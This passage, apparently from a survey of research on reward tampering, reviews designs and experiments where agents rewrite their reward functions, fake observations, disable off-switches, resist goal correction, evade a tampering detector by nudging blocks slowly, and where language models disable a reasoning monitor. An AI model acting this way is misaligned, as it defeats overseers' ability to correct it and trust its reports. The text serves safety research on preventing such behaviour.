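The hedonistic agent makes the change, since no outcome can be worth more than a utility of 1 at every step. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its inflated scores. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well even after the rewrite, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, so it keeps its original goal.

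Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent adopts by modifying itself is still optimal under the original utility function. They let the agent make any change at any time, so the result also holds for agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves. They admit that the agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because they measure performance by the original function, which the agent maximises.

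The realistic agent is an earlier name for the TI-considering agent, and the ignorant agent plans much as the TI-ignoring agent does. The ignorant agent's indifference looked like a defect in 2016 because it left the agent open to self-damage, but the 2021 paper describes the same indifference as an advantage because it leaves the agent open to correction. By contrast, if designers give the realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to replace that function. If they meant it to keep learning its goal, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, and it may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

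### Learning a goal that the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does nothing to prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for what they will learn about their goal without influencing what they learn. They borrow the term "uninfluenceable" for a learning process whose expected result does not depend on the agent's actions.

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function Θ* as a fixed but unknown fact and everything users tell it as evidence. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

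P(Θ* | data) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(data | Θ*)

Suppose the agent on the grid gives equal probability to the intended settings and to their reverse. Gathering the rocks then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, and so does gathering the diamond. An answer from a user who is right 90% of the time would make the agent 90% confident in one of the two settings. It could then expect 1.6 per step if the answer was rocks and 0.8 if it was diamonds, an average of 1.2, so it has a good reason to visit the user. If it wrote the answer itself, the answer would be equally likely under both hypotheses, so its confidence would stay at 50% and its expected reward at 0.

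The forgery is worthless only because the agent knows how its data arose. It can't learn P(data | Θ*) from experience, since it never observes the intended reward, so its designers have to specify this distribution. One proposal is to assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want. That assumption doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted, so the agent might mistake damage it caused by accident for a genuine message. If the specified distribution errs in the other direction, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

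The counterfactual design avoids this formula. The agent predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. On the grid, the harmless policy could be walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can work out that, under this policy, its function would have rewarded diamonds, and nothing it does to the setting squares changes that. But the agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner adds a penalty for breakages. If the robot had stayed beside its owner, the vase would not have broken and the owner would not have added the penalty, so the robot may disregard it.

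Agents of both kinds still have a motive to seek information about their goal. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. As a safeguard, they suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The user could then replace a troublesome process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

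### What a corrupted reward can teach

A learner also needs feedback it can learn from, and the reward alone may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that observes a possibly false reward in each state. If the true reward in state s is R(s), the agent observes C(R(s)), where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reward.

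The robot has as much reason to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes as the reward it gets in the shower. For every possible world with true rewards R(s), there is another in which the true rewards are 1 − R(s) but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. If every form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

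Even when corruption is limited, an agent can still lose most of the available reward. Suppose ten states are open to corruption but at most two are actually corrupt, most states have a fairly high true reward, and the agent can move freely. An ordinary learner can still miss 0.9 of the maximum reward at every step, or 1 − 1/n if n states are open to corruption. The same is true of an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. After visiting every state, it will settle on the one that seems best, but in one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state has the lowest true reward and the state that seemed worst has the highest.

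The result changes if the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, which the 2017 paper calls decoupled feedback. Take two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1, with at most one state corrupt. An agent without decoupled feedback observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could still be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and both times it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second, it can be certain that these are the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for either one to be wrong.

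More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of those states are always uncorrupted. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time, but this could take very long. With ten states, four actions and an expected travel time of at most five steps between any two states, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps.

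Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could get such feedback from stories that convey human values, from occasional careful evaluations by people, or by watching an expert. They consider the first two safest. Decoupled approval, a later training method, builds on the same principle. The voting argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it asks about, so if people everywhere are wrong about the same thing, the false answer gets the most votes.

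### The delusion box

Even an agent that protects its reward function may falsify the observations fed into it. The realistic chess player would not change its goal of earning reward, but it might change the chess program to report wins that never happened. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in 2011 with a "delusion box". *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes how it works. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses a function d, which turns the observation the environment sends, oₑ, into the one the agent receives, o = d(oₑ). A reinforcement learning agent can choose a d that makes the observed reward always 1.

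Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box gives an average reward of at least p. Leaving it alone gives at most rp + (1 − p), because the agent can earn no more than 1 if there is no box. So using the box is better once p is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 77% if r is 0.7. The agent can reach that confidence by exploring.

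Ring and Orseau argue that agents would also use the box if their goal was to reach a certain observation or to predict their observations correctly. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

Everitt and colleagues build a version of the problem into their grid. The agent's camera shows four squares at a time, and visiting a certain square lets the agent add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent observes the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If it also navigates by this camera, the fake diamonds make it harder to find its way. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this drawback and so strengthens the motive to tamper.

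A reward function based on the agent's entire history of actions and observations could in principle prevent this. In the grid, it might give a reward only if the agent moves one step up, moves one step right and stops, which is the best honest solution. But the designers would have to know that solution to write the function, and they could then program it directly. The function also wouldn't work against an agent that replaced it, because it would no longer determine the agent's reward.

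### Rewards computed from beliefs

Hibbard addresses the delusion box by computing reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its latest observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, which he cannot see or hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness by that belief. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the real world. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid delusions, because delusions would stop him from noticing if something was wrong.

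He works through two simple cases. In one, the agent can observe a true-or-false variable that is reset at random every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it keeps watching the variable, it will be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it sets its own observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it keeps watching. If the score had instead depended on matching the observation, the agent could have dictated every observation and scored 1.

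The agent avoids delusion here because it needs fresh information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it would place no extra value on undistorted observations. He demonstrates the result with examples and doesn't claim to have proved it for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's approach also makes the designers' task harder. They have to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the function should look for. One of his examples gives a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must then find matches for John Smith and his health in its learned model. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and that even a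 good model is only an approximation.

A utility function can depend on the world's state and still fail to discourage delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function equal to the reward signal after any delusion has altered it. The delusion is part of the world's state, so the agent gets maximum utility in states where something has fixed its signal at 1. Designers must therefore define reward by the right part of the state, such as the dogs' health, rather than by the signal that reports it.

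Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares his approach with his own reasons for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values both now, so he judges that future to be bad, even though he might be content in it. The example concerns a change in values rather than a false observation, so it is closer to the TI-considering agent than to the delusion box. He needs the model to foresee the change and his present values to reject it. His example of a wrong model is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

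### When people are the reward process

An agent whose reward depends on human approval can also raise that reward by changing the people who judge it. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tries to remove this motive by comparing people's judgements before and after each action. Suppose people would rate a course of events at 0.6 before the agent acts and at 0.9 afterwards. The 0.3 increase measures how much the action changed the people rather than improving the world. In the strictest version, an action that causes any such increase gets a value of 0.

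An alternative is to judge everything by the values people held on a fixed date. The agent would then gain nothing by changing anyone, but its goals would fall out of date as people's values changed. If the designers built in regular updates, the agent might have a reason to remove them, because each update would replace the values it was acting on. Hibbard therefore lets the values change as people do and penalises only actions that make people easier to please. The strict version of this penalty would discourage honest persuasion as well as manipulation, because a doctor who explains why an unpleasant treatment is worthwhile also raises her patient's rating of it.

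The agent learns from past cases which actions have this effect, so the protection depends on how well it generalises to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will generalise well, and suggests that designers may have to settle for an estimated probability that it will.

### Combining the designs

No single design covers every kind of tampering, but many designs can be combined. Everitt and colleagues give the most detail on a TI-ignoring agent whose reward depends on its beliefs. At step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(Bₜ; Θₖ), where Bₜ is the belief it expects to hold at step t under its current model. Rewriting the reward function later doesn't change Θₖ, and taping a fake diamond to the lens doesn't persuade the agent that it has a real one. Under their assumptions, the agent has no motive for either kind of tampering.

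The combination creates a new difficulty, because the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then favour the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent might therefore resist further training of its model, but a TI-ignoring agent would not. If the function misreads some beliefs from the start, either agent could earn reward by coming to hold them.

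All of these designs require more than ordinary reinforcement learning does. In current-RF optimization, the agent must predict future states and apply its reward function to those predictions. A program that scores descriptions of states can evaluate as many imagined futures as needed, but a human judge or a clinical trial can't. Designers could train a model to predict the judge's scores, but the agent would then maximise the predicted scores, even where they are wrong.

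Wu and Tang's models did no such planning. They wrote a program, and the training code then scored it with whatever test function was in place at that point. The nearest equivalent of current-RF optimization would be to score each program with a copy of the tests made before the model began. That copy would have to be out of the model's reach, so for this kind of learner, the redesigned objective again requires restricting access.

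A trained agent also may not do what its objective rewards. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and the designers' wishes, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and the goals the trained model acquires. Everitt and colleagues analyze only outer alignment. Their diagrams can show that an objective gives no reason to tamper, but a network trained on it might still tamper out of a habit learned elsewhere. The designs also don't fix flaws in the reward function itself, so an agent in the boat-racing game could satisfy all of them and still circle the checkpoints.

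### An open option that no longer tempts

A commitment mechanism restricts an agent's access to its reward signal but leaves any motive to tamper in place, just as the ropes left Ulysses longing to steer towards the Sirens. A redesigned objective removes the motive but leaves the agent able to tamper, so it gives no protection if the designers have made a mistake and the agent can still gain by tampering. Restricting access gives some protection even then, and it also stops accidental tampering. The restrictions can be weaker if the redesigned objective has removed the agent's motive to look for gaps in them.

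The TI-considering agent also has reason to use commitment devices itself. Like a sophisticated planner, it foresees that its later self may have different preferences, and it would give up some reward to prevent that. On the grid, it commits itself to gathering rocks by avoiding the user. If it could lock the two settings permanently by giving up some reward, it would, and its designers could then no longer correct it.

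The TI-ignoring agent resembles the naive planner that kept putting off its report. Naivety harmed that planner, but here it is useful because it lets people change the agent's goals. The agent won't protect its reward function from anyone, including outsiders who want to corrupt it, so its designers have to protect it themselves.

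## Experiments with simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers can give an agent access to anything, including the settings that control its behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach in a set of test worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. One tests whether an agent will take a small reward that damages its later behaviour.

### Whisky and gold

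The agent has to walk to a gold coin worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky near its path is worth another 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its actions that it picks at random, to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. An episode ends only when the agent reaches the coin or after 100 steps.

Suppose the coin is four cells past the flask. After drinking, the agent follows its own plan in one step out of ten, and its random moves cancel out on average, so it advances about a tenth of a cell per step. Ignoring the walls, it needs about 40 steps instead of 4. The agent therefore gains 5 points from the whisky and loses about 36 from the extra steps.

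Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent based on Q-learning, for a million steps. It learned to drink the whisky and scored less as a result. They then gave it the update rule of Sarsa, and this version learned to walk around the flask. The two rules differ in how they value the state s′ that follows an action:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

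Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will take the best next action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, a′. The best thing to do after drinking is still to walk straight to the coin, so Q-learning makes the naive planner's mistake of valuing the drunken state as if the agent could do that. Sarsa avoids this mistake because its values account for the stumbling. Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when each update covered three steps of actual experience instead of one.

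Sarsa learned to avoid the drink only after taking it many times. Each new episode restored the normal exploration rate, so the agent could learn from drinking without lasting damage. If the effect of the first drink had been permanent, the agent would have had to do the rest of its learning at the raised exploration rate.

Learning from actual behaviour has a drawback in another of the grids, where a cell on the agent's route has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this off-switch by pressing a button off the direct route. A2C, which also learns from the actions it takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow with Q-learning ignored the interruptions, as intended, but only after Leike and colleagues made it learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one it had proposed. Everitt and colleagues' theoretical work describes this trade-off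 between avoiding damage and accepting correction.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) later reused the whisky world, shrinking it to four cells by two. It also biased the random moves away from the coin, because random moves would otherwise hinder the agent little in such a small grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the whisky world for language models.

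Drinking lowers the reward the agent observes, so correct values are enough to prevent it. They don't help when tampering raises the observed reward. In a third grid, an agent earns points for every tomato that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket.

### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) looked for something like addiction in a learning program, starting from a 2004 model by the neuroscientist David Redish. A temporal difference learner's prediction error normally shrinks to zero as it learns. Redish supposed that cocaine produces a positive error that no prediction can cancel, so the value of anything leading to the drug keeps growing.

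In the video game Snake, the player steers a snake that grows by one cell with each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Behzadan and colleagues used an 8×8 board and added a second item, called the drug. A seed earned 20 points. The drug earned k times as many but lengthened the snake by u cells, making the rest of the game harder. They trained tabular Q-learning agents, which store a separate value for each combination of state and action, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Each of three settings had 20 training runs of up to 22,000 iterations, followed by 100 test games.

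| Setting | Points for the drug | Growth from the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug (k = 1.5, u = 4) | 30 | 4 cells |
| Strong drug (k = 6, u = 8) | 120 | 8 cells |

The baseline agents scored highest and ate mostly seeds. Agents in the other two settings settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues conclude that addictive behaviour can emerge in such agents.

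The evidence for this is weak. The paper derives a sufficient condition for addiction, (k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀, where n² is the number of cells on the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length of 4. The right-hand side is 60, so k would have to be above 55. The paper states that the strong drug meets the condition, but with k = 6 the left-hand side is 5.6. The paper also requires u to be larger than k, so a drug that met both conditions would add more than 55 cells to a four-cell snake on a 64-cell board.

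The baseline is also a flawed comparison because its drug didn't lengthen the snake. The game therefore stayed easier, and agents in the other settings would have scored less even if they had eaten the drug only by accident. The drug in the game also doesn't work like Redish's cocaine, because it gives an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a seed 20 steps away is worth 12% of one available now, so an agent that eats the drug may be correctly maximising its discounted reward.

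None of these agents could remove the drug in advance. Giving them that option would have made the game a simulated version of Ainslie's pigeon experiment, although the theory predicts that an agent with a constant discount rate would not give up any reward for the option.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

Agents in the whisky and Snake worlds could not tamper with the reward signal itself. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied agents that can corrupt every signal their supervisor sends them. Their method arranges the feedback so that an action gains no advantage by corrupting it, rather than trying to protect the signal.

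The supervisor gives approval instead of reward. Approval is a number for how good an action is overall, including its later effects, so the agent can maximise the approval at each step and ignore the future (γ = 0). At every step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor to judge the second, k, which is called the query. The update then changes the probability of the query only:

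θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and d̃ is the approval the agent observes, which a may have corrupted. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient update.

Suppose the supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the approval the agent observes at that step.

| Action taken | Observed approval if the query is "work" | Observed approval if the query is "tamper" |
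|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it took, so it observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner can end up in any of the four cells. If it tampers half the time, queries about working average 6 and queries about tampering average 5. The gap is 1, the correct value, and it stays at 1 however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. The inflated numbers still make individual updates noisier.

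Decoupled feedback can also be used with Q-learning, but the algorithm needs a correction because the agent queries some actions more often than others and so updates their values more often. Without the correction, the algorithm can end up tampering despite the decoupled feedback.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the query is, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action might raise approval only for queries about itself, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. If tampering added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 10p, where p is how often the agent tampers. Working would still score higher as long as p was below 10%. The method could therefore keep tampering rare if it was already rare, but would reinforce it if it was common. If tampering replaced all feedback with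 a constant, the agent would learn nothing from that feedback.

### Blocks that hold the reward

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each number, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting this apple ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

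| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

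The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient had the same rate. Each figure is the average of two training runs. The tampering rates of the two runs usually differed by less than 3 percentage points, but those of the standard agent differed by 20.

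Replacing reward with approval reduced tampering the most. Approval agents tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples, but they did not seek one out, because they gained nothing from future opportunities to tamper. However, this comparison also changed the quality of the feedback. Uesato and colleagues computed approval with a network trained on the true rewards, so the simulated supervisor's feedback already reflected how to do the task. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half.

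Penalties for tampering can fail when an agent learns to evade the detector that triggers them. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when the network detected it, and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. With a standard agent that had not trained against the detector, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes. Testing the detector only on the first agent would have made it seem more reliable than it was.

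A supervisor who uses decoupled approval has to judge actions the agent never takes, which is harder than judging results. The approval must also be accurate, since decoupling does not correct honest mistakes. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the platform, says the platform allows a small range of tampering compared with the real world. It also notes that the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in real tasks, which makes tampering less likely. An assistant that talks to its supervisor all day could hardly avoid the feedback channel the way these agents avoided the blocks.

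### Refusing to learn from an experience

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can answer queries. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead let the agent use its current values to decide which experiences to learn from. Their method, MCVL, is a practical version of current-RF optimization. It works with algorithms that store experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each experience, or transition, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

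The agent begins with some experiences that contain no hacking. From these it trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the long-term return. It then handles each new transition as follows:

1. It compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition in the buffer and continues training.
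2. If they differ, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other also trains on the new transition.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

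The score of an n-step simulation is:

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1, R is the reward model's prediction, and Q estimates the return after the simulation ends. In most of the gridworlds, each copy trains for at least 5,000 updates, so a single check takes at least 10,000 updates.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if no score is wrong by more than ε, accepting a transition can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The bound covers one transition at a time, so small losses could add up. The error can also be large. With γ = 0.95 and 30 simulated steps, a reward model that is off by 0.05 at every step could make a score wrong by almost 0.8. In practice, the same errors affect both copies and partly cancel in the comparison.

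They tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, adding an exploit to each robot's standard task.

| World | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell worth 5 points that the agent reaches by moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a penalty cell | No penalty when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes them all look watered |
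| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds and leave rocks | A switch that makes rocks worth 10 points |
| Reacher | Move an arm's tip to a target | 50 points for holding the tip in one small region |
| Ant | Walk forwards | A bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A bonus for running with the front end low |

In the gridworlds, the clean experiences came from a safe copy of the world without the exploit. For the robots, random movement was enough, because it almost never triggered the exploit. The comparison agents were an ordinary learner, an agent that stopped learning after the clean experiences, and an "oracle" that trained on the true reward. Each had ten runs per world. The ordinary learners learned to use the exploits. MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven worlds, although it had no access to the true reward.

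Much of this success did not depend on the check. In a further test, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the clean experiences, let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of observed rewards, and accepted every transition. This agent matched the oracle in five of the seven worlds. In those five, it was enough to cut the agent off from new rewards once it had learned a good approximation of them, which is itself an access restriction. The agent failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs did worse than the oracle's worst run. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison wasn't fair because MCVL had the help of a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. The forecasting step therefore made a clear difference in only one of the seven worlds.

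Other variants show why the method has to look ahead. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes what the agent does. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value function already favoured the exploit. Replacing a rejected transition's reward with a punishment also worked less well than discarding the transition. The punished examples stayed in the buffer and made the forecast copies less likely to learn the exploit, so later checks had nothing to detect.

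### Where the check fails and what it costs

MCVL protects whatever values the agent has when the check begins. An agent with no clean experiences behaved like the ordinary learner. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe world were enough for all ten runs to avoid the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the check would not stop an agent like the one in the boat race if its reward model had already learned to assign high reward to the checkpoints. A poor starting set of experiences could also entrench bad preferences. Similarly, if the designers later corrected the reward, the agent might discard the corrected rewards because they would change its current values.

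Small changes to the environment weakened the check. Increasing the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten made detection less consistent, though this changed only the environment's appearance. Removing two walls after the safe training had a similar effect. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only with the special simulator, because an agent that predicts its future as seen through the bucket also predicts watered tomatoes. Hibbard's remedy for delusion likewise needs a model that the delusion can't affect.

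Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, where runs took 272 minutes instead of 65. The slowdown depends mainly on how often an unexpected reward triggers a check.

Among artificial agents, MCVL is the closest case to refusing a reinforcing experience. The agent collects the reward but refuses the change that the reward would make to its later behaviour, much like a person who could take a drug once and then erase its effect on their habits. Unlike Ainslie's three pigeons, which learned to peck the early key, the agent didn't learn to refuse. Its designers wrote the rule, and training could not weaken it. MCVL is therefore an imposed restriction that uses the agent's own values to decide what to block.

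### Rewarding an agent for accepting correction

An agent that protects its values may resist people who want to correct them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released October 2025, revised August 2026) addresses this with a method that converts an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. An agent with a corrigible goal has no incentive to avoid changes made through channels its designers have chosen.

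Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update sent during it and one that accepts. Because refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates by other means. The agent then receives the following reward for each action:

R_C = Q(s, a₀) + δ, if it accepts updates

R_C = Q(s, a₀), if it refuses them

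Q(s, a₀) is the return the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward (γ = 0). It therefore chooses the action that would be best if it could not be updated, but accepts updates to earn the bonus.

Suppose a target is worth 32 points and γ is 0.95 under the original goal. The direct route takes five steps but crosses a cell that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. A nine-step route passes a button that disables the signal. With a bonus of 8, the plans compare as follows:

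| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 20.2 | 28.2 |

If the designers only forbade refusal, the agent would press the button, since 20.2 is more than 2.5. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and lets itself be shut down.

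Hudson tested this in a grid with two shutdown cells, only one of which was an approved channel, using 64 training runs per configuration. With both cells active, the transformed agent accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of runs. The signal came 90% of the time, so this was close to the maximum. The standard agent accepted in 6% of runs. An agent that could not refuse instead pressed the button that disabled the approved channel in 62.5% of runs.

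The standard agent's refusals in this grid are weaker evidence than they appear, because they may be a habit left over from earlier training. Hudson first trained every agent on 512 episodes in which it refused shutdown. One configuration could then earn 128 points by accepting shutdown, four times the value of the target, but it accepted in only 9% of runs. Its later training had evidently not overcome the earlier habit.

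A second world is a fairer test because its initial training reinforced accepting and refusing equally. The agent earns a point for each piece of fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggers an update that replaces the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each configuration 32 times and evaluated each run in 1,024 random layouts of 32 steps. In the medium-fruit version, where 40% of the cells held fruit, the standard agent had a rejection rate of 94.78% and an acceptance rate of 5.01%. The transformed agent had a rejection rate of 0% and an acceptance rate of 98.19%.

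The acceptance rates are probably percentages of layouts, not of individual updates, since the agent that could not refuse updates has a rate of only 47.86%. That agent avoided triggering updates. It picked 0.53 pieces of supervised fruit per layout, compared with 8.04 for the standard agent, and also gave up some ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting updates produced an acceptance rate of 88.01% in the medium-fruit version but only 74.41% when fruit was scarce. The transformed agent's rate with scarce fruit was 94.96%.

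Hudson also put the idea into prompts for three language models. The models had to pass coding tests that were impossible to pass honestly, and a monitor read their reasoning as they worked. When the goal was to pass without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do so. No condition simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the result mainly shows that they followed an explicit instruction.

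The transformation also affects the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot alter the reward for choosing it. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to change the goal or the process that evaluates it, even for some goals that the agent has learned incorrectly. However, Hudson's training algorithm bases its predictions of return on observed rewards, so if tampering inflates those rewards, the agent will learn to predict high returns from tampering.

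MONA, a related method from 2025, also has an agent maximise immediate approval, but a person, not the agent, predicts the long-term value. Hudson's version needs less human judgement and depends more on the agent's own predictions. It also requires designers to give the agent a working means of refusal, which is a risk if training fails to teach the agent not to use it. An agent that accepts every update from an approved channel will also accept a harmful one from whoever controls that channel.

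### From toy worlds to larger ones

These experiments show that a mechanism can work when researchers make sure its assumptions hold. Uesato and colleagues supplied a supervisor that already knew the task, Opryshko and colleagues supplied experiences without hacking, and Hudson specified in advance which channels counted as approved. Outside a simulation, most of the effort may go into meeting those conditions.

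Failures are easier to generalise than successes. Leike and colleagues describe their grids as minimal checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a test cannot prove that an algorithm has no problems. The agent that learned to evade the tampering detector had only a few blocks to push, and a more capable agent with more options would be harder to catch.

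Toy gridworlds can't show how often deployed systems tamper, or whether those systems would find an exploit that nobody had built in. Unlike language models, the agents in these experiments started with no knowledge of rewards or supervisors and had to find each exploit by trial and error. None of the gridworlds gave an agent a way to put a tempting reward out of its own reach, so the experiments didn't test whether an artificial agent would learn to do so.

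## Experiments with language models

Restricting a language model's access to its reward process can reduce tampering in two ways. The restriction may only remove the opportunity, so that the model tampers once it regains access. Or it may make the model less inclined to tamper even when it can, because training never reinforced tampering. Researchers have to restore access after training to tell which happened, as Wu and Tang did with their test file. Otherwise a restricted model can seem less inclined to tamper than it is, like the pigeons that seemed patient only because they could not reverse their choice.

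### Grades that count and grades that don't

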